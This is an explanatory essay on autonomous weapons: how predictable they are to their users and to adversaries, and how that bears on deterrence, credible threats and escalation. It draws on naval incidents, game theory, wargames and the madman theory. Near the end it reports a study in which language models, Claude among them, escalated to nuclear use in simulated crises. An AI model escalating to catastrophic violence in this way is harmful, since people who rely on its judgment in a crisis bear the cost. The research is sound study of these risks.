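# Predictable or unpredictable: how autonomous weapons should behave toward an adversary

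## What does it mean for a weapon to be predictable, and to whom?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both define the term this way (Wood 2024, *Explainable AI in the military domain*). The definition covers machines that armed forces have used for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions and close-in weapons that defend against incoming missiles. Most of these contain no artificial intelligence.

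An autonomous weapon is one kind of autonomous system, a machine that, once activated, selects some of its own actions without further human input. A patrol boat that plots its own course is an autonomous system even if it carries only cameras. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats autonomy as the degree of latitude a system has in how it reaches its goals. It distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action, so a machine with little intelligence can still have a great deal of latitude.

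Predictability here means how well a given observer can forecast what an autonomous weapon will do, so it can only be assessed for a particular observer. Diplomats and armed forces widely regard predictability as vital, mostly with the weapon's own users in mind. Adversaries also try to predict the weapon's behavior, and it is less settled whether a military should help or hinder them.

### One vessel, three forecasts

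On September 1, 2022, the Iranian frigate Jamaran pulled two American Saildrone Explorers, small uncrewed surface vessels, out of the southern Red Sea. The vessels were unarmed and were photographing their surroundings, according to the *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) from NAVCENT, the American naval command for the region. They had operated in the area for more than 200 consecutive days without incident. Two American destroyers closed in and launched helicopters, and their crews talked to the Iranian ship. The Iranians released both vessels the next morning.

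Marine Link's *Iran Navy Seizes, Then Releases U.S. Unmanned Surface Vessels in Red Sea* (2022) reported that Iranian state television said the vessels were seized to prevent accidents. Iranian media cited by Janes said the frigate had repeatedly found the vessels in shipping lanes and had warned their operators. But the US Navy said they were in an assigned patrol area at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane.

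At least three people in such an encounter need to predict different things about the vessel. Its own commander wants to know whether it will stay in its area, keep reporting and avoid collisions. The officer on watch aboard a passing merchant ship needs to know where it will be in ten minutes and whether it will give way, but not what its cameras are for. The frigate's captain has the hardest task, which is to work out what the vessel is there to do, whom it is informing and what will happen if sailors put a rope on it. Engineers, allied crews, legal reviewers and political leaders also need to make predictions, but the first three are enough to show the problem.

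In July 2026 American forces struck Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base with three Corsair uncrewed vessels, the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Naval Today's *US sea drones hit Iran's Bandar Abbas Naval Base in first combat use* (2026). An Iranian captain can no longer assume that a small uncrewed boat carries only sensors. On September 10, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit a Saildrone on an "aggressive mission" at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026). *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reports that an American official denied that Iran's video showed a Saildrone in flames. The US military had already dismissed a similar claim four days earlier as a "total lie", according to Euronews' *Iranian forces target US naval drone attempting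 to enter Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Whether or not Iran hit anything, its statement shows that a rival may call a vessel's mission aggressive even when the maker sells that type of vessel for surveillance and data collection.

A few terms from the study of conflict help describe such encounters. A signal is an action or statement that one state uses to tell another about its intentions or resolve. Bringing up two destroyers was plausibly a signal. Deterrence means getting an adversary to hold back because it expects to lose more than it gains by acting. Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, intended or not. A behavior envelope is the set of limits that a system's actions will stay within, however much those actions vary.

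Forecasts can be made at different levels of detail. The US Navy could say where the Saildrones would patrol without saying which way they would turn next. That is enough for a merchant ship if the patrol area excludes the shipping lane and the ship's officers believe the vessels will stay inside it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability through measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, at any scale from a single query to the direction of the whole field. A navy might forecast its annual collision rate quite well and still have little idea what one vessel will do this afternoon.

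### Performing as tested and acting as foreseen

The word "predictable" is ambiguous even for a single observer. UNIDIR published Arthur Holland Michel's study *The Black Box, Unlocked* in September 2020. Its announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), noted that it was still unclear what "predictable" means for an intelligent system. Holland Michel addressed this by separating two properties.

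Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs as it did in tests or in earlier use. Operational predictability is the degree to which anyone can foresee what it will do in a particular setting. (American strategists use the word in another sense when they speak of being "strategically predictable, operationally unpredictable", where it refers to the movements of whole forces.)

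An autonomous patrol vessel that spots small boats 98 times out of 100 in trials, and equally often at sea, is technically predictable. Its commander still cannot say where it will be at noon, because its course depends on which boats turn up. A commander who already knew which boats would turn up would have little reason to send it. A sea mine with an old fuse is the opposite case. Everyone knows it is meant to stay in place and explode if a hull touches it, but its fuse may no longer work.

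Testing mainly addresses technical predictability, and even there it has gaps. Spazian and colleagues list incomplete data, false data and mismatches between the data used in development and the data encountered in deployment. For example, a vessel whose image-recognition system was trained on Californian yachts might do badly among Gulf dhows. Describing its research on data problems, UNIDIR (2021) called some failures of this kind "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Spazian and colleagues also warn of hidden interactions, in which one system's output feeds into another and produces effects that neither system shows alone. This concern is greatest between adversaries, because a navy cannot test its vessels against a rival's current software.

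Prediction does not always require understanding. Wood argues that soldiers who can reliably tell when a weapon will work and when it will not may have all they need to use it responsibly, even if they cannot explain how it works; explanations mainly serve the engineers who design and repair it. Wood compares advanced systems to animals in combat roles, which people learn to work with through close teaming. The argument is persuasive for the vessel's own commander, who can train with it, but offers very little to the frigate's captain, who has only watched it from a distance. More than 200 quiet days are good evidence of how the vessel behaves on quiet days, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave with a warship alongside, or in a war.

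Spazian and colleagues conclude that predictability depends on the environment and on the capacity of whoever is trying to understand the system, and that it is neither static nor universally measurable. A navy can therefore truthfully call its vessel predictable even if a rival captain cannot predict what it will do.

### Forecasting the motion and reading the purpose

The captain is also handicapped by not knowing what the vessel is for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, the robotics researchers Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) describe this problem precisely, using a robot arm that reaches for one of two objects standing close together on a table. An observer who knows which object is the target expects the hand to go straight to it, and they call such a reach predictable. An observer who does not know the target has to infer it from the movement, but the early part of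 a straight reach would suit either object. They call a motion legible if it helps this observer identify the target sooner, as when the hand swings wide, away from the wrong object.

The inferences run in opposite directions, from goal to movement in the one case and from movement to goal in the other. Dragan and colleagues model both by supposing that observers expect efficient action. If C(ξ) is the cost of a path ξ, which rises as the path becomes less efficient, then

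predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

so the cheapest path scores highest. Legibility is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal G, averaged over the duration of the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on, which rewards a path that reveals its goal quickly. The observer estimates P from how efficient the path so far would be if G were the goal. Swinging wide raises C and so lowers predictability, but it can raise legibility. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

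Dragan and colleagues use "predictable" more narrowly than usual, since they assume an observer who already knows the goal. The vessel's commander knows it, but the captain does not. If the shortest route to a patrol area runs close past the captain's naval base, the commander sees the obvious course, while the captain sees an hour of movement that would equally suit an attack. A detour well clear of the base would take longer and puzzle anyone expecting the short route, but it would let the captain rule out an attack much earlier. This laboratory work may not fully apply here, because the robots were designed to collaborate with people, and a captain who suspects a feint may not trust the detour.

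*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) works out when a machine can be legible to friends and obscure to an adversary at the same time. In its example, two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, and a truck must deliver two of the four, which makes six possible pairs. A friendly observer can tell from barcodes which factory each package came from, but an adversary cannot tell the packages apart at all. If the truck takes one package from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend. If it takes both from A, the friend knows the exact pair, while the adversary still has all six to choose from.

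Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by taking the number of goals the adversary still considers possible, subtracting the number the friend still considers possible, and dividing by the total number of goals minus one. Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the best possible result. Taking one from each scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. They also point out that a machine may have to become less legible to its friends to hide more from its enemies.

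The method works only if the planner knows what each observer can sense and the observers sense different things. A commander with an encrypted link to the vessel easily meets the second condition. The merchant ship mostly does not, because its crew and the frigate's crew both rely on radar, radio and their own eyes. The frigate's captain can therefore also read whatever the vessel does to make itself readable to passing traffic.

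### Why a forecast fails

One reason an observer may fail to predict a machine is that its owner hides the fixed rule it follows. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes internal transparency, what a military's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency, openness to outsiders. States are far more willing to offer internal transparency because they fear giving away a technical edge to outsiders. Marijan adds that too much openness about how a system works could show an attacker how to poison its data or interfere with its operation.

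Another reason is deliberate randomness. The owner might write a rule that picks one of three patrol routes each morning with equal probability. Game theorists call such a rule a mixed strategy. The owner knows the odds but not the route until the machine picks it, and a spy who stole the rule could predict the route no better than the owner.

The remaining reason is unforeseen behavior, which can occur without a fault. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, reduce predictability to the question of what an AI system will do, and observe that a system free of errors may still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and impossible to foresee at deployment. For example, a vessel ordered to stay near a foreign warship and obey the collision rules might block a narrow channel even though its code works as written.

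| Source of unpredictability | Own commander | Rival captain | Merchant ship | Effect of publishing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Can forecast | Cannot forecast, except by watching and guessing the rule | Cannot forecast, unless the owner shares the parts that concern navigation | Removes it |
| Deliberate randomness | Knows the odds, not the draw | Knows neither, unless the rule leaks | Knows neither, unless the owner shares the odds | Reveals the odds; the draw stays open |
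| Unforeseen behavior | Cannot forecast | Cannot forecast | Cannot forecast | None, since no one foresaw what the rule would produce |

Only secrecy can make a weapon unpredictable to an adversary without making it less predictable to its commander. Randomness makes the weapon somewhat harder for the commander to predict, but the commander can choose how much and can limit the random choice to harmless options. Unforeseen behavior is useless to everyone as a policy, and how much of it the law allows a commander to accept is a separate question.

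A rival who sees an uncrewed vessel turn suddenly can't tell whether the cause was a hidden order, a random draw or a software fault. In September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to Hormuz. The US military later said that one of its underwater drones had "malfunctioned" during a survey (Xinhua, *Iran's IRGC says hit U.S. sea drone in Hormuz Strait*, 2026). Even if that explanation was true, it came after the point at which a captain would have had to respond.

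### The tension

A captain deciding whether to leave a patrol vessel alone needs to know how it will behave, such as whether it will fire first or turn away when a ship comes within 500 meters. A captain deciding how to seize or sink it needs the same facts, because a vessel that never fires first is safe to approach and one that always turns away at 500 meters is easy to herd. The Saildrones in the Red Sea, for example, threatened no one, and a frigate's crew could lift them out of the water.

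Hiding the rule doesn't solve the problem, because it deprives the captain of the grounds for holding fire as well as a plan of attack. The truck appeared different to its two observers, but the vessel can't reassure one captain while keeping another from planning an attack, because both are the same person, looking at the same radar screen.

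## Why would a military want its rivals to be able to predict its machines?

Rivals decide what to do by predicting what will happen next. If a rival captain expects an autonomous patrol vessel to shoot back, he or she may leave it alone, and the vessel's owner gets what it wanted without a fight. A military therefore has reason to help rivals predict some of what its machines will do, even though rivals could also use that knowledge to plan an attack.

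*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists the conditions that the economist Thomas Schelling set for a threat to deter a rival. The rival must understand the threat and believe it, and the threat must endanger something the rival values. The rival must also believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. Schelling called this last belief an assurance, and without it the threat gives no reason for restraint. If a boat will attack a frigate whether or not the frigate keeps its distance, the frigate's captain may as well shoot first.

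In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a case in which the United States can make a credible threat but cannot credibly promise to stop. During a war in the South China Sea, it sends out stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. The fighting then destroys the satellites that would carry new orders. Two weeks later the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible then sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the submersibles off, and China breaks off the negotiations.

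### Making a threat believable

In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Carrying out that threat would have brought Soviet retaliation on American cities, so a rival could reasonably expect the United States to back down. Schelling responded that, to make such threats credible, a government should leave itself almost no choice about whether to follow through. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea through the decades that followed.

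In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon later distinguished two ways to make a signal credible, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilizing troops.

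A small calculation shows how the two differ. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, write that a state is willing to fight if

pv − c > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it would win and c is the cost of the war. Suppose a government values a strait at 10, has a 60% chance of winning it and expects the war to cost 8. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −2, so the government would rather give way, and any threat it makes is a bluff. Now suppose it makes a public promise that would cost it 3 to break. Giving way is now worth −3, so it will fight.

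Sinking costs doesn't change whether the government would fight, because the money is gone either way. It persuades a rival because only a government that values the strait highly would spend the money. A government that values the strait at 10 would not pay 11 to scare a rival away, even if it were sure the bluff would work. One that values it at 20 might pay, and it would also fight, since its expected gain from fighting is 0.6 × 20 − 8 = 4.

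Many real signals combine both mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also makes fighting more attractive later by raising the chance of winning. In his model, unlike models with only one of the two mechanisms, a state can sometimes bluff successfully.

Autonomous weapons are a poor way to sink costs against an equal. Sterbenz and Trager argue that sending cheap machines can make a threat believable against a much weaker state, because carrying out the threat would also be cheap. But an equal can do heavy damage in return, and sending a few drones does little to show that a state is willing to accept that damage. Machines also make poor tripwires. A tripwire force, such as the American troops in South Korea, is too small to stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would push their government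 into the war. Losing a drone creates no such pressure. If autonomous weapons make threats between equals more credible, it will mostly be by tying hands.

### Handing over the trigger

A public promise makes it harder to back down, and a machine with pre-set orders could make it impossible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compare this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car. A computer will carry out even a ruinous threat unless its programmers have told it to weigh the consequences.

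Committing machines in advance to a course of action can make a rival back down only if the rival sees the commitment and believes it cannot be undone. Both are difficult with software. A rival captain can watch an autonomous boat but cannot read its code, and even a captain who had read it would not know whether engineers had since replaced it. The owner might also be able to call the boat off by radio. Leys considers machines programmed to strike North Korea automatically if its troops crossed the border in large numbers. To rule out a recall, the United States would have to program them to cut off contact with American commanders at the moment of the strike. Because commanders could not then correct a mistake, a software glitch or a large military exercise could start a war that nobody could stop.

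Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, describes a defender that has set up a naval blockade with autonomous weapons and tried to warn an advancing fleet that the weapons will attack any ship that comes within a set distance. The outcome depends both on whether the weapons reliably follow that rule and on whether the fleet knows about it.

| | The fleet understands the rule | The fleet does not |
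|---|---|---|
| The weapons reliably follow it | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| The weapons do not reliably follow it | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four, because both sides know where the line is and what happens if a ship crosses it. A tripwire bluff may deter just as well until someone tests it. In brinkmanship deterrence, neither side knows what the weapons will do. Whether a threat that leaves something to chance can deter is a separate question. Sacks also suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous mode could signal determination, though the fleet would still need some way to tell that the switch was real.

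Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more credible, using preregistered experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Some read an ambiguous threat, and others read an explicit nuclear threat that Russia would carry out by either automated or non-automated means. Explicit threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made respondents more willing to give in. All three studies also found some evidence, though inconsistent, that automation made threats more credible or effective. Automated threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased public support for military spending. The public, though not the members of parliament, also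 thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. Respondents were judging a hypothetical threat, so the results are weak evidence of how a government would act with its own cities at risk.

Reiter doubts that governments want to tie their hands. Fearon had argued that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, despite the greater risk of war. Reiter replies that leaders fear being drawn into the wrong war, so they sink costs instead, which keeps their options open. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), a chapter of the same book, he finds that no state has given a computer the power to start a war on its own.

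The usual counterexample is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as automatic and largely irrevocable. But Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. In their account, a person still decided whether to launch, which supports Reiter.

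However, Reiter's evidence is about decisions to go to war. Navies already let close-in weapons fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval, so they may be more willing to let a patrol boat return fire.

### "It will fire back"

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss a commitment of this smaller kind in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. A country could declare, "If you fire at our autonomous ship/aircraft/vehicle, it will fire back defensively." They combine this with a "shoot-second posture", in which the machine never fires first. They compare the declaration to a driver announcing he will keep to the right and suggesting others do the same.

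The two halves match Schelling's threat and assurance. Suppose a rival captain gains 2 from destroying the vessel and loses 5 from return fire. If return fire is certain, shooting first is worth 2 − 5 = −3, while holding fire is worth 0. If the captain puts the chance of return fire at q, shooting is worth 2 − 5q, which is below 0 whenever q is above 0.4, so return fire does not have to be certain to deter the captain. But q is lower if the first shot might sink the vessel before it can respond, so the threat is stronger if other vessels nearby will respond too.

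Holding fire is worth 0 only if the captain believes that the vessel will not attack anyway. The promise never to fire first gives the captain reason to believe this. If both sides adopt the whole rule and believe each other, neither captain gains by shooting and neither side's machines will fire first.

The threat is also credible because it is small. Most governments would probably want an armed vessel to defend itself anyway, so automating its defense commits them to little more. Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a claim to have built a "dead hand" that would start a war with no way for a leader to stop it. They think such a claim would not be credible. A rival that suspected a hidden off switch might cross the line to find out. The state would then have to either fight a war or admit that it had bluffed. If it admitted the bluff, rivals might doubt its modest declarations too.

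Even if a rival believes that a vessel will fire only when fired upon, a sensor error can make it fire first. Suppose each vessel mistakes something harmless for incoming fire once in 10,000 encounters. If two such vessels meet 1,000 times, there are 2,000 chances for a mistake, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. When a mistake happens, the mistaken vessel fires, the other correctly returns fire, and each navy can point to a log that records its own vessel as firing second.

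Human supervision may not prevent this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defense system targeted a British aircraft. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it, and both people aboard the aircraft died.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a first shot. In Leys's South China Sea scenario, the war begins when an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defense system as hostile and attacks it. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, and each government accuses the other of provoking it. A rule against firing first doesn't settle whether a radar lock or a warning shot counts as firing. It also doesn't cover actions that involve no shooting. The Jamaran's crew took two Saildrones without firing at them, and China seized an American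 submersible drone in December 2016. A rival that knows the rule can choose actions like these, which fall just short of triggering a response.

Finally, the gain from shooting first may grow. If destroying the vessel becomes worth 6 to the captain, even a certain loss of 5 from return fire no longer deters the attack. Horowitz and Scharre cite submarines in the First World War. The existing rules for attacking merchant ships required submarines to surface, which made them vulnerable. Those rules did not survive because attacking without warning gave too great an advantage.

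### Did anyone intend it?

Horowitz and Scharre raise a second problem, which remains even when a machine works properly. If an autonomous vessel fires on a country's forces, that country may not know whether any human intended it. The shot could be a deliberate message from the other side's leaders, or the result of an instruction someone wrote months earlier without imagining this situation. Human crews raise similar doubts because they sometimes exceed their orders, but they can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and adapt it to what is in front of them. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre judged that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand such broad guidance. That judgment is too sweeping for today's models, but a rival still can't tell how a particular vessel interpreted its instructions.

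Such doubt can help end a crisis. Leys imagines a Russian air defense battery in Syria shooting down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia says the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. The United States, which does not want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, can treat the claim as grounds for a diplomatic settlement. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes, but adds that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their own credibility.

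A government that intended an attack can also blame the software. If rivals learn that this excuse works, they can test each other's defenses at little risk. The excuse would be easier to judge if governments publicly declared the rules their machines follow. If a vessel that is supposed to fire only in self-defense fires after being shot at, its government can hardly blame a malfunction. If the vessel fires on a ship that did nothing, a malfunction is more plausible, though other governments couldn't tell it from a deliberate breach of the declared rule.

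### Playing it out

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) uses a wargame to explore how such encounters might develop. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded many autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda describes the game move by move in a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank.

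The crisis began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but it had little effect. American and Japanese forces then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

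Next, China followed its AI's direction and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

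Wong and colleagues report that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. In Fukuda's account, the clearest example is the missile defenses near the Senkakus. China did not act, which might mean that the signal deterred it or had no effect. Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

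They found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda puts more weight on two other causes. The players could not tell what principles guided the other side's machines, and they felt little reluctance to attack equipment with nobody aboard. Both causes can be seen in the events from the puzzling blockade to the sunken submarine. The game cannot show how much each cause contributed, because all three operated at once.

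Fukuda also points out that American and Japanese caution let China decide when to escalate. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at the front, a combination that RAND considers less likely to lead to escalation. China left more decisions to AI and kept more people in harm's way.

A single exploratory game can reveal a path to war that planners had not considered, but it can't show how likely that path is. Other players might have ignored the destroyer or taken the autonomous missile defenses more seriously. Estimating such effects takes repeated games in which only one condition changes. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomized trial for *Algorithmic Stability*, varying what experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's use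 of AI.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports simulated nuclear crises played by language models, in some cases against copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude, each with high credibility, reached nuclear use on turn 4, and the match ended on turn 7. The study calls this a "credibility trap", in which each side believed the other's threats and escalated instead of backing down. But two copies of Gemini, with low credibility, reached nuclear use on the first turn, and two copies of GPT-5.2, also with high credibility, reached it on turn 6 of a 40-turn match. These three matches do not show that credibility speeds up escalation, but the Claude match shows that two sides can believe each other's threats and still fight. The study links this to Lebow's 1981 argument that the effect of credibility depends on what each side has committed itself to do. Similarly, being able to predict a vessel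 gives a captain a reason to hold back if it is known to fire only when fired upon, but not if it is known to keep advancing whatever the captain does.

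## Does unpredictability itself deter?

A rival captain might also leave a machine alone because nobody knows what it will do. Sacks called this brinkmanship deterrence, and it seems to weaken the case for letting rivals predict a machine. The reasoning comes from Schelling, who wanted to explain how a government could gain any advantage from the threat of a nuclear war it would never choose to fight.

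### A threat that leaves something to chance

Suppose a government threatens all-out war if a rival enters a strait, but the rival knows that the government would rather lose the strait than fight such a war. The government could instead say only that it might fight, hoping that the uncertainty will deter the rival. Schelling thought this usually failed, because the government would be admitting that it could still choose whether to fight, and the rival could guess that it would choose not to.

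His solution was for the government to give up some control over the outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other obeys, the threat is hard to believe, since both would die. If he moves closer to the edge instead, he may slip, so the other climber has a reason to give in even though neither expects anyone to jump. Governments take a similar risk when they put forces on alert or send troops into a disputed area, because a false alarm or a panicking officer could start a war that neither government ordered.

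Some invented numbers show why this can work. Losing the strait would cost the government 10, and all-out war would cost it 1,000, so it will never choose war. But it might accept a standoff with a 0.5% chance of ending in war, because the expected cost is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. War would cost the rival 1,000 as well, but the strait is worth only 3 to it. The same standoff therefore costs the rival 5 for a prize of 3, and it should give way. If r is the risk of war, the threat works roughly when

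3/1,000 < r < 10/1,000

The risk must be large enough to make the rival leave but small enough for the government to accept. This range exists only because the government cares more about the strait than the rival does. If the rival cared more, the government would leave instead.

Real governments don't know r. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which neither the climber nor the onlookers know exactly how likely a fall is. But a threat that only risks war has an advantage over a threat of certain war. If a rival ignores it and no war follows, that doesn't show the threat was a bluff. Like someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette, the rival has no reason to think the next round is safer.

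### Could a machine supply the risk?

Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner cannot stop it, and it runs until the rival complies. Armed autonomous vessels could be a weaker version of this box. Suppose a vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake each time it encounters a rival frigate, and one such mistake in ten leads to war. The risk of war over 500 encounters is then about 0.5%, which is within the range above. The owner never has to order an attack, and the rival can bring the risk close to zero by keeping its frigates at home.

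Unpredictability can deter a rival only if the rival knows the risk exists. A vessel's error rate is hidden in its software, and even the owner may not know it well. A navy could announce that its vessels sometimes fire by mistake, but the announcement would also alarm its allies and every merchant crew in the strait.

Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments avoided this difficulty by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Russia's automated launch system was switched on. They acknowledge that doubt on this point could weaken such a threat. In their first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line from 10.9% to 20%. Respondents in that study read that a computer rather than Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, a strongly worded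 sentence that the later studies dropped. The experiments mainly tested tied hands, because Russia promised that its response would be certain. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the public's fear of accidents could help a state that is trying to raise the perceived risk.

Threats of this kind also require Schelling's assurance, meaning that the rival must be able to lower the risk by complying. An autonomous vessel that is equally likely to malfunction whether a rival captain advances or retreats gives the captain no reason to retreat.

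If the owner can easily recall the vessels, the rival may wait for it to back down. If it can't, the danger continues after the rival has complied, as when Leys's imagined submersible sank a cruiser during a ceasefire. Schelling's box avoids both problems by stopping when the rival meets the demand. A real vessel would need a reliable way to recognize that the dispute was over, and the rival would have to believe that the vessel had one.

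### Leaders who seemed mad

No navy has tested this conclusively with autonomous vessels, but several leaders have tried to make opponents fear what they might personally do. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg set out this "madman theory" in a 1959 lecture. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus (2019) recounts that Ellsberg described two kinds of leader whose extreme threats others might believe. One is so unpredictable that opponents see at least a 1% chance of him doing anything at all. The other is entirely predictable but has unusual goals, such as total victory whatever the consequences. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice.

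Richard Nixon named this idea the "Madman Theory". In 1969 he secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that an alarmed Soviet Union would push North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge (2020) explain in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* that he picked forces whose movements the public and American allies were unlikely to notice. Soviet officials noticed that something had changed but had no idea why. The alert also forced commanders to relax some safety rules, and a bomber carrying nuclear weapons nearly had an accident. Nixon had created a real risk, as Schelling's theory requires, but Moscow did not know how to reduce it.

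Nikita Khrushchev was more successful at seeming dangerous. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to settle the status of Berlin and threatened war if they refused. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him a madman. But Nixon, who met him as vice president, thought his table-pounding was for show, and Western leaders did not believe he would start a nuclear war over Berlin. Khrushchev also moved missiles to bases near the city to intimidate Washington, but American intelligence largely missed them. He backed down, tried again with John F. Kennedy in 1961, and eventually settled for walling off West Berlin.

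Even a leader who convinces rivals that he is mad has trouble persuading them that he will stop once he gets what he wants. Seitz and Talmadge argue that such a leader becomes predictable to his own disadvantage, because rivals expect more threats whatever they concede. They cite the American air strikes on Muammar Qaddafi's Libya in 1986 and the invasion of Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2003, both against leaders the United States regarded as mad. The United States was much stronger than either country, so a weaker opponent might have given in instead of attacking.

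McManus argues that the effect depends on the kind of madness opponents perceive. Some leaders seem to weigh consequences but have extreme preferences, while others seem not to weigh consequences at all. Either trait may be limited to one issue or extend to everything the leader does. McManus chose one case for each of the four combinations.

| What opponents perceived | On one issue | On everything |
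|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences, pursued rationally | Adolf Hitler over the Sudetenland | Saddam Hussein |
| Failure to weigh consequences | Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin | Muammar Qaddafi |

McManus expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help a leader most. In 1938, Hitler's opponents at first thought his extreme demands were about uniting Germans, so it could seem that giving him the Sudetenland would satisfy him. But this type of leader is also the easiest to predict, so he is a poor example of the benefits of unpredictability. Opponents believe they know what he wants and what will happen if they refuse.

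Four cases cannot establish a general rule, but McManus also tested the idea statistically. *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) finds that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges before a crisis starts. During a crisis, the reputation is sometimes harmful but may help under certain conditions. McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem, which fits Seitz and Talmadge's point about leaders who cannot promise to stop. In a correction to the paper, McManus (2019) reported that a coding error had changed all the main regression results, though most of the changes did not affect the conclusions.

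Some evidence also favors seeming mad. McManus cites psychological studies in which displays of anger and emotional volatility won concessions in negotiations. She also cites a mathematical model by Acharya and Grillo in which a rational leader sometimes gains by pretending to be crazy. However, the negotiators in those studies risked far less than governments do, and the model depends on a narrow definition of craziness.

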